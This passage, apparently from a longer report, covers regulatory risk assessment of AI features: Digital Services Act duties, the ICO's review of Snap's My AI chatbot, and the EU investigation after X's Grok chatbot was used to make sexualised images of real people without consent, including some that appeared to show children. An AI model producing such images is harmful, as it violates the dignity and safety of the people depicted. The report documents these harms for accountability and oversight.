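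The law requires companies to consider both the severity and the probability of a risk, as does the cost-based rule, but it sets no maximum error rate. The company makes the first judgement about whether a new function is critical. The public may learn of that judgement long after the launch, because companies have until three months after receiving their yearly audit report to publish the assessment. They can also remove confidential information from the published version.

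The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can request information sooner. In March 2024 it questioned eight large services, including Google Search, about generative AI, and named hallucinations among the risks. The Munich court considered the DSA only as a possible defence against liability, so its ruling doesn't show whether Google properly assessed AI Overviews before launching them.

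UK data protection law imposes a similar duty when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, applied it to My AI, a chatbot that Snap gave to all Snapchat users in April 2023 and placed at the top of their chat lists. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the privacy risks before launch, particularly those to children. Snap revised its assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO accepted the new version and closed the case without issuing an enforcement notice.

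My AI remained available throughout, so users had the feature for about 13 months before the ICO was satisfied with an assessment that should have been done before launch. The case concerned the quality of that assessment, and the ICO didn't measure how often My AI gave harmful answers. Its provisional criticism of Snap never became a final order.

### Grok's image editing on X

In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to have Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, alter photographs that other people had posted. Many used it to make sexualised pictures of real people. As with Meta's Muse Image, the people in the pictures hadn't consented.

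The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated these figures, which count images rather than victims, from a sample of 20,000 images out of roughly 4.6 million. Nearly two-thirds of the sample would have been sexualised, so sampling error hardly affects the total. Only about 100 images in the sample would have appeared to show children, which gives that figure a margin of error of about 20%. How the researchers classified the images probably affects the estimates more than sampling error does.

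Outsiders could make such an estimate because Grok posted its pictures publicly, which gave them a total to divide by. There is no such total for the defamation suits. The estimate also shows that the failure was common enough for a small test to find, as were Google Earth's fakes.

X responded on 9 January by allowing only paying subscribers to make image requests to Grok in public posts. Free users could still use the image tool elsewhere, such as in the separate Grok app. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block users from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal.

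The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions in the EU, and whether it had submitted the required report before deploying them. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Opening the investigation was not a finding against X. The Commission would need internal documents and their dates to establish whether X did the assessment, because the number of abusive images can't show this.
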